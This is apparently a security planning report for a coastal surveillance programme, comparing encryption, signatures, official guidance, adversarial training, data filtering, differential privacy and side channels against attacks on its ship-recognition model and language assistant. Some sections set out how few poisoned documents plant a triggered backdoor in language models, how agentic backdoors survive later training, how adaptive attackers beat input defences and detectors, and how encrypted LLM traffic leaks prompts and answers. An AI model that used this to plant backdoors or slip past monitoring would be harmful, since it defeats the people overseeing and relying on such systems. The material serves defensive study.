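Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data without decrypting it. The client encrypts a picture or a question, and the server does arithmetic on the encrypted numbers. It returns an encrypted answer that the client decrypts. The server's owner can see only ciphertext, the encrypted form of the data.

The price is large. *TurboFHE* (2026) describes a scheme called CKKS as particularly well suited to language models, because it packs many numbers into each ciphertext and computes on them approximately. A CKKS ciphertext is a pair of polynomials with very large coefficients. *Cachemir* (2026), which uses the scheme for models of up to 8 billion parameters, sets the polynomial degree at 65,536 and the coefficient size at 1,763 bits. At full size, one ciphertext takes up

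2 × 65,536 × 1,763 bits ≈ 29 megabytes.

The ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers. Stored as ordinary 16-bit values, they would take up about 66 kilobytes, so the ciphertext is roughly 440 times larger. A server that has to move and multiply that much data cannot run within a few percent of normal speed.

Besides size, the nonlinear steps in language models are a problem. CKKS handles addition and multiplication directly, but the server has to approximate these steps. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference*, report that current methods struggle to compute them both efficiently and precisely. They propose using a different scheme, TFHE, for those layers and running it on a GPU.

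The technique has nonetheless moved beyond toy models. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation…*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran all 32 layers of a widely used open language model on encrypted input, using one H100 GPU. The input was 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words), and many of the reports that the coastal assistant reads would be longer.

Published speed comparisons need careful reading. *Cachemir* compares measured times for its own modules with times calculated for its rivals from the number of operations each needs and the average time per operation. Planners who want a slowdown factor should time their own model on the hardware it will use. For the coastal system, homomorphic encryption might suit an occasional question about one very sensitive picture, sent to a server that the programme does not trust, but it is unlikely to suit live video.

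It stops the server from reading the client's picture, but the client can still read the answers and use them to copy the model. A painted deck also has the same effect whether or not the picture is encrypted.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single pixel of a picture changes its hash completely. To sign a file, the holder of a private key combines the key with the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that the file hasn't changed since.

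The NSA recommends signing original datasets and having each person sign the revisions they make, using signature methods that resist quantum computers. It also recommends a signed, append-only ledger so that nobody can alter the history of the data without leaving a trace. Each time a training run opens the database, the software should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, the run should stop and a full audit should follow.

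A signature proves that nobody has altered the data since it was signed and, if the sender has kept the key safe, who sent it, but not that the data is true. NSA similarly says that content credentials, which are signed records of where a piece of media came from and how people have edited it, cannot by themselves show whether the content is "true".

If each drone signs its pictures as it takes them, an intruder who later alters one on the ground server will break its signature, and the retraining job can reject it. Signing early leaves less time for tampering, but it can't protect against deception that happens before the camera takes the picture. If a smuggler paints the boat to mislead the model, the drone signs a genuine picture of the painted boat, which passes every signature check however often the programme repeats it.

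Labels are harder to protect because people create them later. An attacker with a labeller's password can attach a false label and have the portal sign it under the labeller's name. Once someone discovers the theft, the programme can use the signatures to find every label signed from that account since the password leaked, remove them and retrain on the rest. Without the ledger, it might have to discard the whole month's labels.

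Many public image datasets are lists of web addresses, some of which expire. An attacker can buy an expired address and replace the picture behind it. According to the NSA, controlling enough addresses to poison a dataset effectively often costs about $1,000, and sometimes as little as $60. Hashes work well against this attack if the dataset's curator recorded one for every picture before any were replaced. A developer can then discard any download that no longer matches its hash, though this also discards some pictures that a website has only resized.

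The other method targets sites such as Wikipedia, which publish copies of their content at known times. An attacker edits pages just before the copy, leaving editors no time to correct them. NSA cites an analysis suggesting that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia in this way. Longer review periods and unpredictable copying times would help, but hashing the published copy would not, because the false text is already in it. This affects the coastal programme if it starts from a free pre-trained model, which may have been trained on poisoned data that the programme never handled.

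Programmes should also sign model files, together with the hashes of the dataset, training code and settings that produced them. Megas and colleagues give managing settings a 1 because an AI system's performance depends closely on them. For the same reason, programmes should protect the input detector's threshold as carefully as the model. Drones should also check version numbers, because an old model still carries a valid signature and an attacker who knows its weaknesses may try to reinstall it.

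### What the official lists recommend

The three American publications overlap but serve different purposes. The joint guidance is a finished list of practices for protecting data. The *Cyber AI Profile* ranks security outcomes, and the overlay outline selects controls for predictive AI, such as the ship model, from NIST's catalogue.

| Control | NSA and partners | Megas and colleagues: priority for securing AI | NIST's overlay outline |
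|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Zero trust | 2 | Partitioning, process isolation |
| Access rules | Based on how sensitive the data is | 1 | Least privilege, with detailed advice |
| Mutual authentication | Not among the ten practices | 3 | Session authenticity |
| Query limits | Not among the ten practices | Outside reference only | Monitoring for unusual activity |
| Encryption in storage | AES-256 | 1 | Protection at rest |
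| Encryption in transit | TLS with AES-256, or post-quantum | 3 | Not listed |
| Data in use | Secure enclaves, encryption | 1 | Process isolation, output filtering |
| Integrity and origin of data | Three of the ten practices | 1, under stored data | Integrity checks, provenance |
| Backups | Not among the ten practices | 2 | Not listed |

Megas and colleagues give data in transit a 3 and comment that standard practices apply, which probably means that AI adds little to the usual advice. The score is not a reason to leave the radio link unencrypted. They give data in use a 1, and their explanation is about a model revealing sensitive information in its answers. They contrast an ordinary database query, which returns a controlled set of records, with an AI search, which retrieves material by meaning and is harder to confine. A trusted execution environment would not solve that problem, so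 the 1 should not be read as support for trusted hardware.

The overlay outline does not list every control a programme needs. NIST describes the list as incomplete and assumes that the organisation has already put in place the standard controls for a moderate-impact system. A programme that has not done so cannot use the outline on its own. The coastal programme should also check whether "moderate" fits, since a failure in a military system could have more serious effects.

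Both NIST projects are unfinished. The comment period for the *Cyber AI Profile* closed in January 2026, and NIST held further working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, the project page, now titled *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and had no later draft. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence".

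The overlays are behind schedule. NIST had planned to release public drafts of the general and predictive AI volumes by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. In early December, the page for the project, renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October, listed only the 2025 concept paper and the January outline. Even when final, the overlays will be voluntary for the organisations NIST addresses. The outline uses attack labels from the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, but NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. A programme using the outline now should record which edition its labels come from.

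Little in these lists rests on measurements of how well a control works. The web-poisoning figures in NSA's guidance measure how cheap an attack is, and they justify checking hashes because the check catches that kind of substitution. The case for signatures rests on well-studied mathematics, and the query-limit calculation applies simple arithmetic to a guess about how many queries an attacker needs. The best measurements are of the overhead of trusted hardware. NIST's priorities are informed judgement from workshops and working sessions with government, industry and universities, and Megas and colleagues call them "proposed".

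An attacker who knows how defenders distinguish an attack from ordinary change can mislead them. NSA advises that gradual changes in a model's performance more likely come from data drift, the natural change in inputs over time, while abrupt changes more likely indicate an attack. That is reasonable for an intruder who acts quickly, but the intruder with the labeller's password spread the changes over three weeks and could as easily have taken three months.

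## Choosing defences for the model and its training data

Network and storage controls do little to stop an attacker who paints a deck to fool the model, or who enters a false label through a labeller's genuine account. Defences built into the model and its training are meant to deal with such attacks. Most of them reduce accuracy or add computing time even when no one is attacking, and their published scores often come from tests against a weaker attacker than the one a programme will face.

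### Adversarial training

Adversarial training hardens a model by attacking it while it learns. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

*x* is a picture, *y* is its correct label, and f_θ is the model with adjustable parameters θ. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and E is the average over the data. The attacker can add any change δ from the set S to the picture. The inner maximum is the loss under the most damaging change allowed. The outer minimum is the lowest average loss that any choice of θ can achieve when every picture carries such a change.

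Developers can only approximate the inner step. The training software starts with a small random change to the picture and calculates the gradient, which shows how to adjust each pixel value to raise the loss. It then moves every value a fixed step in that direction and trims any change that exceeds the limit. Bartoldson and colleagues repeat this ten times per picture and limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255 of its range, or about 3%, which people barely notice.

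The ten rounds make each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Faster versions can collapse partway through training and leave a model with little real resistance. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the basic fast method collapsed half the time. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs collapsed, and the small model classified 50.45% of attacked pictures correctly. The only method that scored higher in the same comparison needed several times as much computation.

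Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures they still classify correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The best scores have hardly changed since 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% that year, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists another 2024 model at 75.28%. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters…*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) reached 74.32% with about 35% of the computation used to train the 2024 model they compared theirs with. Attackers limited to changes of 3% still defeat the best models on a quarter of the pictures.

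| Models | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 98 defended models (Bunzel) | 87.5% | 53.4% |
| CIFAR-10, most robust of those models (Bunzel) | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, best 2026 model (Stalder and colleagues) | 90.1% | 74.3% |
| ImageNet, average of 30 defended models (Bunzel) | 73.1% | 46.7% |

ImageNet's photographs are larger and more varied than CIFAR-10's, and attackers are allowed only half the CIFAR-10 limit. The ship model's task is probably closer to ImageNet than to CIFAR-10, so the last row is the more worrying one for the coastal programme.

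The defence also makes models less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bunzel compared 184 defended models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design and found that the defended models were, on average, 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. The most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, about thirteen times the 0.5% error rate of the best undefended model of any design.

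More computing power will not close the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and estimate that reaching that with current methods would take 25,000 top-end processors about 3,000 years. Part of the shortfall comes from a flaw in the test. Roughly a tenth of the attacked images no longer look like what they are labelled as, so people also score around 90%.

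The set S matters more to the coastal programme than any of these scores. A painted deck changes a few hundred pixels by a large amount, so it falls outside the set of small changes used for every figure in the table. Stalder and colleagues warn that adversarial training may fail against kinds of change not seen in training, and can even make a model more vulnerable to them. The programme would have to define its own S, containing plausible deck patterns seen through haze and from different heights, and measure robust accuracy again.

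### Why the attacker must know the defence

A gradient-based attack can fail for reasons that have little to do with the model's strength. Suppose designers compress every picture as a JPEG before passing it to the model. Compression rounds numbers off, which spoils the gradient calculation, so the attack software can't calculate which way to change the pixels, even though the model still has all its weak spots. Researchers call this gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the compression can replace it with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over several draws of the noise.

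*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence, using images of shop web pages read by an AI agent. With JPEG compression, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With added noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The attack test used only 60 pages, so each figure could be off by several points, but the drops are much larger. More elaborate defences that clean the input with a generative model have a similar weakness. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes them as particularly susceptible to adaptive attacks once the attacker calculates the gradients accurately.

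The definition of an adaptive attack in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) still suits a contract. The attacker designs the attack after the defence has been fully specified, and may use everything known about it. If the defenders then change something, the attacker may adapt the attack again. The paper also advises scoring each picture against whichever attack works best on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the model on 30% of pictures, and no picture falls to both. Each attack alone leaves a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each picture reduces it to 40%.

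A test with an uninformed attacker takes little effort and is still worth running, but *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) treats it only as a sanity check. The paper also considers it a red flag when an adaptive attack does no better than an uninformed one, because the adaptive attack was most likely badly designed. Overstated results used to be common. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's developers retested more than 50 defended models and found that the reported robustness of most was more than 10 points too high.

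AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence, so RobustBench also accepts custom attacks, which it describes as complementary but impossible to standardise. Stalder and colleagues show why both are useful. Their noise and filtering raised one model's score from 61.6% to 69.6% under ordinary AutoAttack, but only to 67.2% under a version that averages over the noise. The defence still helped against an attack they tailored to their own filter, though some of the extra benefit against larger changes disappeared, and they suspect gradient masking. It is a good sign when a supplier reports such weaknesses in its own defence. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that defences against prompt injection also need testing by informed attackers.

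### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee that holds whatever method the attacker uses. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the model on all of them and returns the most common answer. A small change by the attacker gets lost in the noise and cannot shift the vote far. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, give the size of the guarantee as

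R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The noise has standard deviation σ, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. The winning class gets a share pA of the votes and the runner-up gets pB. The function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 − (−1.28)) ≈ 0.64.

No change shorter than 0.64 can alter the system's answer. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

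The main drawback is the extra computation. The system only samples the noise, so it has to estimate each share cautiously, and a cautious estimate from few samples gives a small radius. With σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the guaranteed radius is about 0.75 if 100 copies all get the same answer, and about 1.6 if 10,000 do. A large server can run the copies in parallel, but a drone that processes ten pictures a second would have to run its model 1,000 times a second to guarantee the smaller radius.

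Smoothing also reduces accuracy, because noise hides detail. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives figures for an earlier method that measures changes by adding up their absolute sizes. On CIFAR-10, that method certified 69.8% of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 29.2% at a radius of 3. Without noisy pictures in training, the figure was about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. The paper's own method certifies more pictures than standard smoothing and is almost ten times faster.

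Some evidence also suggests that the guarantee is conservative. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied smoothing to a model that detects intrusions in network traffic. In every comparison, the model resisted attacks more often than the certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 points. The measured figure is a little generous because it excludes inputs that the model already got wrong, and because the attackers developed their changes on a different model.

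A radius of 0.64 is small compared with the change a painted pattern makes to a picture. Turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a change of length √3 ≈ 1.73, which is more than twice the radius. A pattern that covers 20 by 20 pixels and shifts each colour value by 0.3 makes a change of length √(1,200 × 0.3²) ≈ 10.4, about sixteen times the radius. Cullen and colleagues add that such guarantees are unlikely to cover rotating or shifting the picture. The guarantees also don't cover poisoning or model theft.

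The certificate also does not mean that the answer is correct. A model that labelled every picture a fishing vessel would earn a certificate for each one. If an attacker has already altered a picture enough to fool the model, the system may certify the wrong answer. Cullen and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can see the certificates can rule out changes that would fail and search among the rest, so outside users should not receive them.

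Smoothing doesn't seem worth using in the coastal system. An attacker who wants to change thousands of pixels by tiny, exact amounts usually has to alter the image after the camera has taken it, and the drones' signatures already expose that sort of tampering. Smoothing makes more sense in systems where strangers upload their own image files.

### How few poisoned samples are enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an attacker must control a certain share of the training data or only a certain number of documents. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed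 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack counted as successful if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed, so adding clean data is a weak defence.

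Gibberish is easy to teach a model to produce, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the behaviour would survive commercial models' safety training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a different planted behaviour. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested survival directly in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the first stage of training, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that run computer commands. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model carried out the planted action on about 92% of triggered test prompts, where a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. With only 2,500 poisoned documents and a different trigger, the figure was 1.4% in a single run. So 250 poisoned documents will not always be enough, and a harmful action that has to survive later training seems to need far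 more. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

For some attacks, the share of training examples that are poisoned does matter. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used a subtler method to give language models a hidden preference. In their tests, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000.

None of these experiments trained an image classifier like the ship model, so a programme should not write "250 pictures" into its risk assessment. But an attacker with a labeller's password could plausibly poison the model by altering several hundred pictures. Public data is even more exposed. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that the $60 attack through expired web addresses could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or around 40,000 of the public collection's roughly 400 million images.

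### Filtering the training data

A poisoning filter examines records before training and removes the suspicious ones. One common type converts each picture into a list of numbers that describes its content, then flags pictures whose numbers are far from those of others with the same label. Filters for text may check for unusual word frequencies or use a language model to assess each example.

Filters that work well against clumsy attacks can miss subtler ones. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught 100% of the examples that contained a conspicuous trigger word. Against the hidden-preference attack, neither caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the judge had a full description of the attack's method and purpose. The same filters flagged between 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did about as well as random removal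 would. Having another model rewrite every answer did not reliably stop the attack either.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a smaller test with a similar outcome, in which 100 poisoned examples were hidden among 5,040 harmless ones. Most filter settings found none of the poisoned examples. The best setting reached an F1 score of 0.378, where 1 means catching every poisoned example and flagging nothing else.

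Even a good filter has trouble stopping an attack that needs only a few planted documents to survive. If 250 are enough and an attacker plants 25,000, the filter has to remove more than 99% of them. Hu and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their own attack, and recommend preferring trusted data sources and checking an agent's actions before they run.

Filters also throw away good data. *TraceGuard* (2026), which proposes its own filter, warns that removal rates can differ between data sources, which changes the mix of the remaining data. If the coastal store gains 50,000 pictures a month and a filter wrongly flags 5%, the programme loses about 2,500 good pictures. Many of these will show rare boats, which look unusual to a filter for the same reason that they are hard for the model to learn. It is better to quarantine flagged pictures for a person to check than to delete them. It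 also helps to compare how many pictures the filter removes from each class of vessel.

Checking the finished model can catch some of what filters miss. When Draganov and colleagues asked poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge flagged something odd in 100% of tests, but it also did so in 30% of tests on a clean model. The questions were much less effective on models that showed the preference only after a trigger. A model that labels ships cannot answer questions, but testers can add coloured shapes to pictures of fast boats and check whether the label suddenly changes.

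### Input detectors and the false-alarm problem

An input detector runs alongside the model and checks inputs for signs of manipulation. One simple design runs the model on the original picture and on a slightly blurred copy. A large difference between the two outputs raises the suspicion score, and a score above the threshold triggers an alarm. This design doubles the computation for each picture, but the time people spend on false alarms is usually the larger burden.

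Suppose a system receives one million normal inputs and 100 attacks a day. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal inputs would catch about 99 attacks a day and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

- Real attacks flagged: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- Normal inputs flagged: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000
- Share of alarms that are real: 99 ÷ 10,099 ≈ 1%

If each alarm takes a minute to check, the day's alarms take 168 hours, which is a full day's work for 21 people on eight-hour shifts. After a week, most people would start dismissing alarms without checking them.

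The trouble is that attacks are rare, so raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add only one real alarm a day. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one normal input in 10,000, a hundred times fewer than before. Raising the threshold might achieve that, but the detector would also miss more attacks. If the detection rate fell to 60%, analysts would get 160 alarms a day, 60 of them real, and 40 attacks would go undetected.

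A second check helps more if it uses different evidence from the first. Suppose that radar confirms 90% of the real alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones. Analysts would then receive about 89 real alarms and 100 false ones, few enough that a small team could handle them. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Comparing several frames from the same camera would help much less, because a patch of glare that triggers the detector in one frame will probably still be there in the next.

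An adaptive attacker who knows how the detector calculates its score can search for a pattern that both fools the model and keeps the score low. If this cut the detection rate from 99% to 20%, the analysts would still get 10,000 false alarms a day, but only 20 real ones. Bunzel names detectors as one of the main families of defence, but a buyer can't use *VanillaBench* or RobustBench to compare them, because *VanillaBench* covers only adversarially trained models and RobustBench scores classification. A programme should ask the supplier for the false-alarm rate on the programme's own pictures, taken in the weather where it operates, and for the detection rate against an attacker who has studied the product.

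### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn from a model about a single training record. Take any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set O of possible trained models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

P[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in O] + δ.

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of any result. The parameter δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions and should be well below one divided by the number of records. With 50,000 pictures, that means well below 0.00002.

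Differential privacy limits how much an adversary can learn through membership inference. If an adversary initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain photograph was in the training data, studying the model can raise that confidence to at most e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), ignoring δ. This limit is 73% if ε is 1 and 99.97% if ε is 8, so a supplier who advertises differential privacy without giving ε has promised very little.

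The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) describes its two main steps as clipping gradients and adding noise. For each training example, the software calculates how that example alone would adjust the model, and shrinks the adjustment if it exceeds a fixed size. It then adds the adjustments together and mixes in random noise before updating the model, so that no single example can change the model by much more than the noise does.

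Handling each example separately slows training and uses more memory, and the noise lowers accuracy. Larger batches reduce the accuracy loss because the noise stays the same size while the useful signal grows, but they need more computation. Accuracy tends to drop most on rare classes. If the store holds only thirty pictures of one type of smuggling boat, noise that hides the influence of any one picture may also hide the combined influence of all thirty.

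DP-SGD has become easier to apply to large models. Waheed and colleagues developed and tested a version only on images and tables, then ran it unchanged on a language model with three billion parameters. This is good evidence that the method is practical, but it does not show that the resulting model is accurate enough for a particular job.

The differential privacy guarantee covers a single record, but a programme may need to protect something that appears in many records. If the store holds 40 photographs of the same vessel, the privacy-loss limit for the vessel as a whole is roughly 40 times ε, which is too weak to be useful. The guarantee also does not hide general facts about the data, such as how many of the pictures come from one harbour. Waheed and colleagues know of no defence with a theoretical guarantee against inferring such facts. They also note that a defence can affect attacks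 it was not designed for. For example, adversarial training can make a model leak more about its training data.

Monthly retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee. If each month's model has an ε of 1, a photograph that stays in the store for a year contributes to twelve models, and its ε values add up to 12. More careful accounting gives a lower total, but the total still grows with every release. If the programme removed each photograph from the training set after three months, it would contribute to at most three models, for a total ε of at most 3, but the ship model would have fewer pictures of rare boats to learn from.

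## Checking where encryption and network controls weaken the model's defences

A programme can choose good encryption, network controls and model defences and still get less protection than expected. An encrypted link stops an eavesdropper from reading the coastal assistant's summaries, but it also prevents a network monitor from detecting an instruction hidden in a ship's name.

### Packet sizes and timing

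Encryption hides what a message contains, but not its length or when it passes. With the ciphers that TLS normally uses,

size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant.

Language models are unusually exposed to eavesdropping on encrypted traffic because they produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. Anyone watching the connection can subtract the constant number of bytes that encryption adds to each message and work out the length of every token.

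Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, measured how much text those lengths reveal. Using past answers from the target assistant, GPT-4, they trained one language model to turn the lengths for an answer's opening into words, and another to continue from there. On 10,000 test answers, the reconstruction captured the topic of 54.5% of the opening segments and came very close to the original wording for 28.9%. The paper's abstract presents these as shares of whole responses, but the success rate for whole responses was 38%. Openings are easier because assistants tend to start with stock phrases.

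On captured network traffic, the success rate for openings ranged from 53% for one OpenAI service to 18% for the company's programming interface, which sent tokens in pairs. The attack also worked on Microsoft's Copilot, although the attacking models were trained only on GPT-4 output. Success depended heavily on knowing the assistant's style, and the rate fell to 5% when Weiss and colleagues trained the models on general text instead.

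An eavesdropper may be able to identify the topic of an encrypted conversation without decrypting it. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested this for one topic, the legality of money laundering. The researchers put 100 versions of a question about it to 28 commercial models, repeating each version 100 times, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the size and timing of the encrypted packets. Their score combines the share of target conversations a classifier finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier gets 100%, and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and 71% for the most resistant one.

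Their most alarming result is a projection. If only one conversation in 10,001 were about the topic, an eavesdropper could supposedly find a fifth of such conversations on 17 of the models without a single false alarm. The published figures suggest that the test was too small to establish this. When the eavesdropper tries to find half of the conversations, the projected share of correct alarms drops for several models from 100% straight to 10.5%. A single false alarm among 2,343 test questions, a fifth of the unrelated ones, would produce that number:

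- False alarms per 10,000 conversations: 10,000 ÷ 2,343 ≈ 4.27
- Share of alarms that are correct: 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

A test of that size cannot show whether 10,000 conversations would produce no false alarms or a dozen, and with a dozen, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. McDonald and Bar Or themselves advise interpreting the results conservatively. The leak is real, but there is little evidence that it would allow mass surveillance without errors.

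They also tested three fixes on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model that was both very exposed and hard to protect.

| Fix | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding random text to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | More bandwidth |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in jumps |
| Injecting dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

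Sending tokens in groups worked much better on most of the other models in this simulation. It was less reliable in services that already grouped tokens. One of Alibaba's models sent about four tokens at a time, and the classifier still scored 99%.

OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, all after the researchers had collected their data. Other providers declined or did not reply. According to Microsoft's public account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), the padding on the company's Azure service reduces the attack enough that it is no longer a practical risk. A score of 92.9% can be consistent with that assessment, because a slightly worse classifier can produce far more false alarms when the topic is rare.

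Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) report less reassuring results in *NetEcho*, finding full defences in only one of seven common ways of deploying language-model applications. In tests on medical and legal applications, they recovered on average about 70% of the information in each conversation, including the user's questions. Their attacker has an account on the same application and collects sample conversations beforehand. The attack is probably easier on specialised applications because their conversations resemble one another. The coastal assistant is specialised too, so a partner agency's account would be more useful to an eavesdropper than it looks.

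Padding also leaves the timing visible. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded teams of AI agents working on ten kinds of task. A classifier identified the task from the encrypted traffic about 85% of the time. When they removed every measurement based on size, which roughly imitates perfect padding, the classifier was still right 54–59% of the time, against 10% for guessing. They ran the models on their own server, and the classifier chose from a known list of tasks, so an eavesdropper on a busy network would probably do worse.

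Some of the timing leak comes from speculative decoding, which operators turn on to save money. The system guesses several tokens ahead and keeps the correct ones, so easy text arrives in bursts. An abstract that Schneier reproduces in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reports that an observer could identify, with over 75% accuracy, which of 50 prompts a user had sent, for four versions of the technique. When the model's answers were more random, accuracy fell to as low as 24% for one version, still above the 2% expected from guessing.

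For the coastal assistant, the simplest fix is to send each summary only when it is complete. Analysts do not need to see it appear word by word, so a wait of a few seconds barely affects them. This hides the length of each token, although the total length and the delay remain visible.

The drones have a similar leak that involves no language model. Suppose a drone sends a full-size picture only when it recognises a patrol boat. Someone ashore with a radio receiver cannot decrypt the picture, but can notice the burst of traffic on the encrypted link, which reveals the model's answer. A crew preparing an evasion attack with a painted deck could then learn whether the paint had fooled the real model, without needing an account or using up any query limit.

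The drone could hide its answers by sending one picture-sized message every minute, filled with random data when there is nothing to report. That is 600 messages on a ten-hour flight. If only 30 were otherwise needed, the link carries 20 times as much traffic. The report of a real sighting may also be delayed by up to a minute. Constant transmission uses more battery power and makes the drone easier to locate by radio. The programme might reasonably send small labels on a fixed schedule and hold most of the pictures until the drone lands.

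### Encryption and inspection

Many organisations look for attacks by reading network traffic. Under older versions of TLS, a monitoring device with a copy of the server's private key could decrypt recorded traffic without interfering with it. TLS 1.3 creates fresh keys for every session, so a copy of the server's key is no longer enough to decrypt the traffic. NIST's *Now Available*, an announcement of guidance on the problem, confirms that some techniques that worked with TLS 1.2 do not work with TLS 1.3.

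A monitor that cannot read the traffic can record only that an approved connection carried three megabytes. It cannot screen a report for injected instructions, compare an uploaded picture with known attack patterns, or detect thousands of near-identical queries from one sender. If the plan for the coastal system places input screening on the network, the encryption team may disable it without knowing it exists.

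The usual answer is "break and inspect", in which a network proxy poses as the server, decrypts the traffic, examines it and encrypts it again before sending it on. The proxy then holds readable copies of everything that passes through it, which makes it an attractive target. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) records that the NSA published an advisory on managing the risks of this practice. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security* warns that every system behind such a product is potentially affected.

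The proxy also takes over certificate checking from the user's browser. The browser sees only the proxy's certificate, so it cannot tell if the proxy has accepted an impostor server. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, found four appliances that did not validate certificates at all. Eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, a hash function so weak that attackers have forged certificates with it. Makers have had years to fix these faults, so the results are weak evidence about products on sale now, but they are a good reason for testers to check whether the programme's own proxy rejects bad certificates.

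Mutual authentication makes inspection even harder. A proxy in the middle does not hold the drones' private keys, so it cannot complete a connection in a drone's name. The programme can either exempt the drones from inspection or have the proxy authenticate them and confirm their identities to the server. In the second case, an intruder who takes over the proxy can upload poisoned pictures under any drone's name.

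The screen is better placed on the server, just after decryption and before the model receives the input. The connection then stays encrypted from end to end, and the screen checks exactly what the model will receive. However, the programme needs a screen at every model instead of one at the network's edge, the security team has to collect logs from all of them, and an intruder who controls the server can switch its screen off. Sending the logs immediately to a separate machine at least preserves a record up to the moment the screen is switched off.

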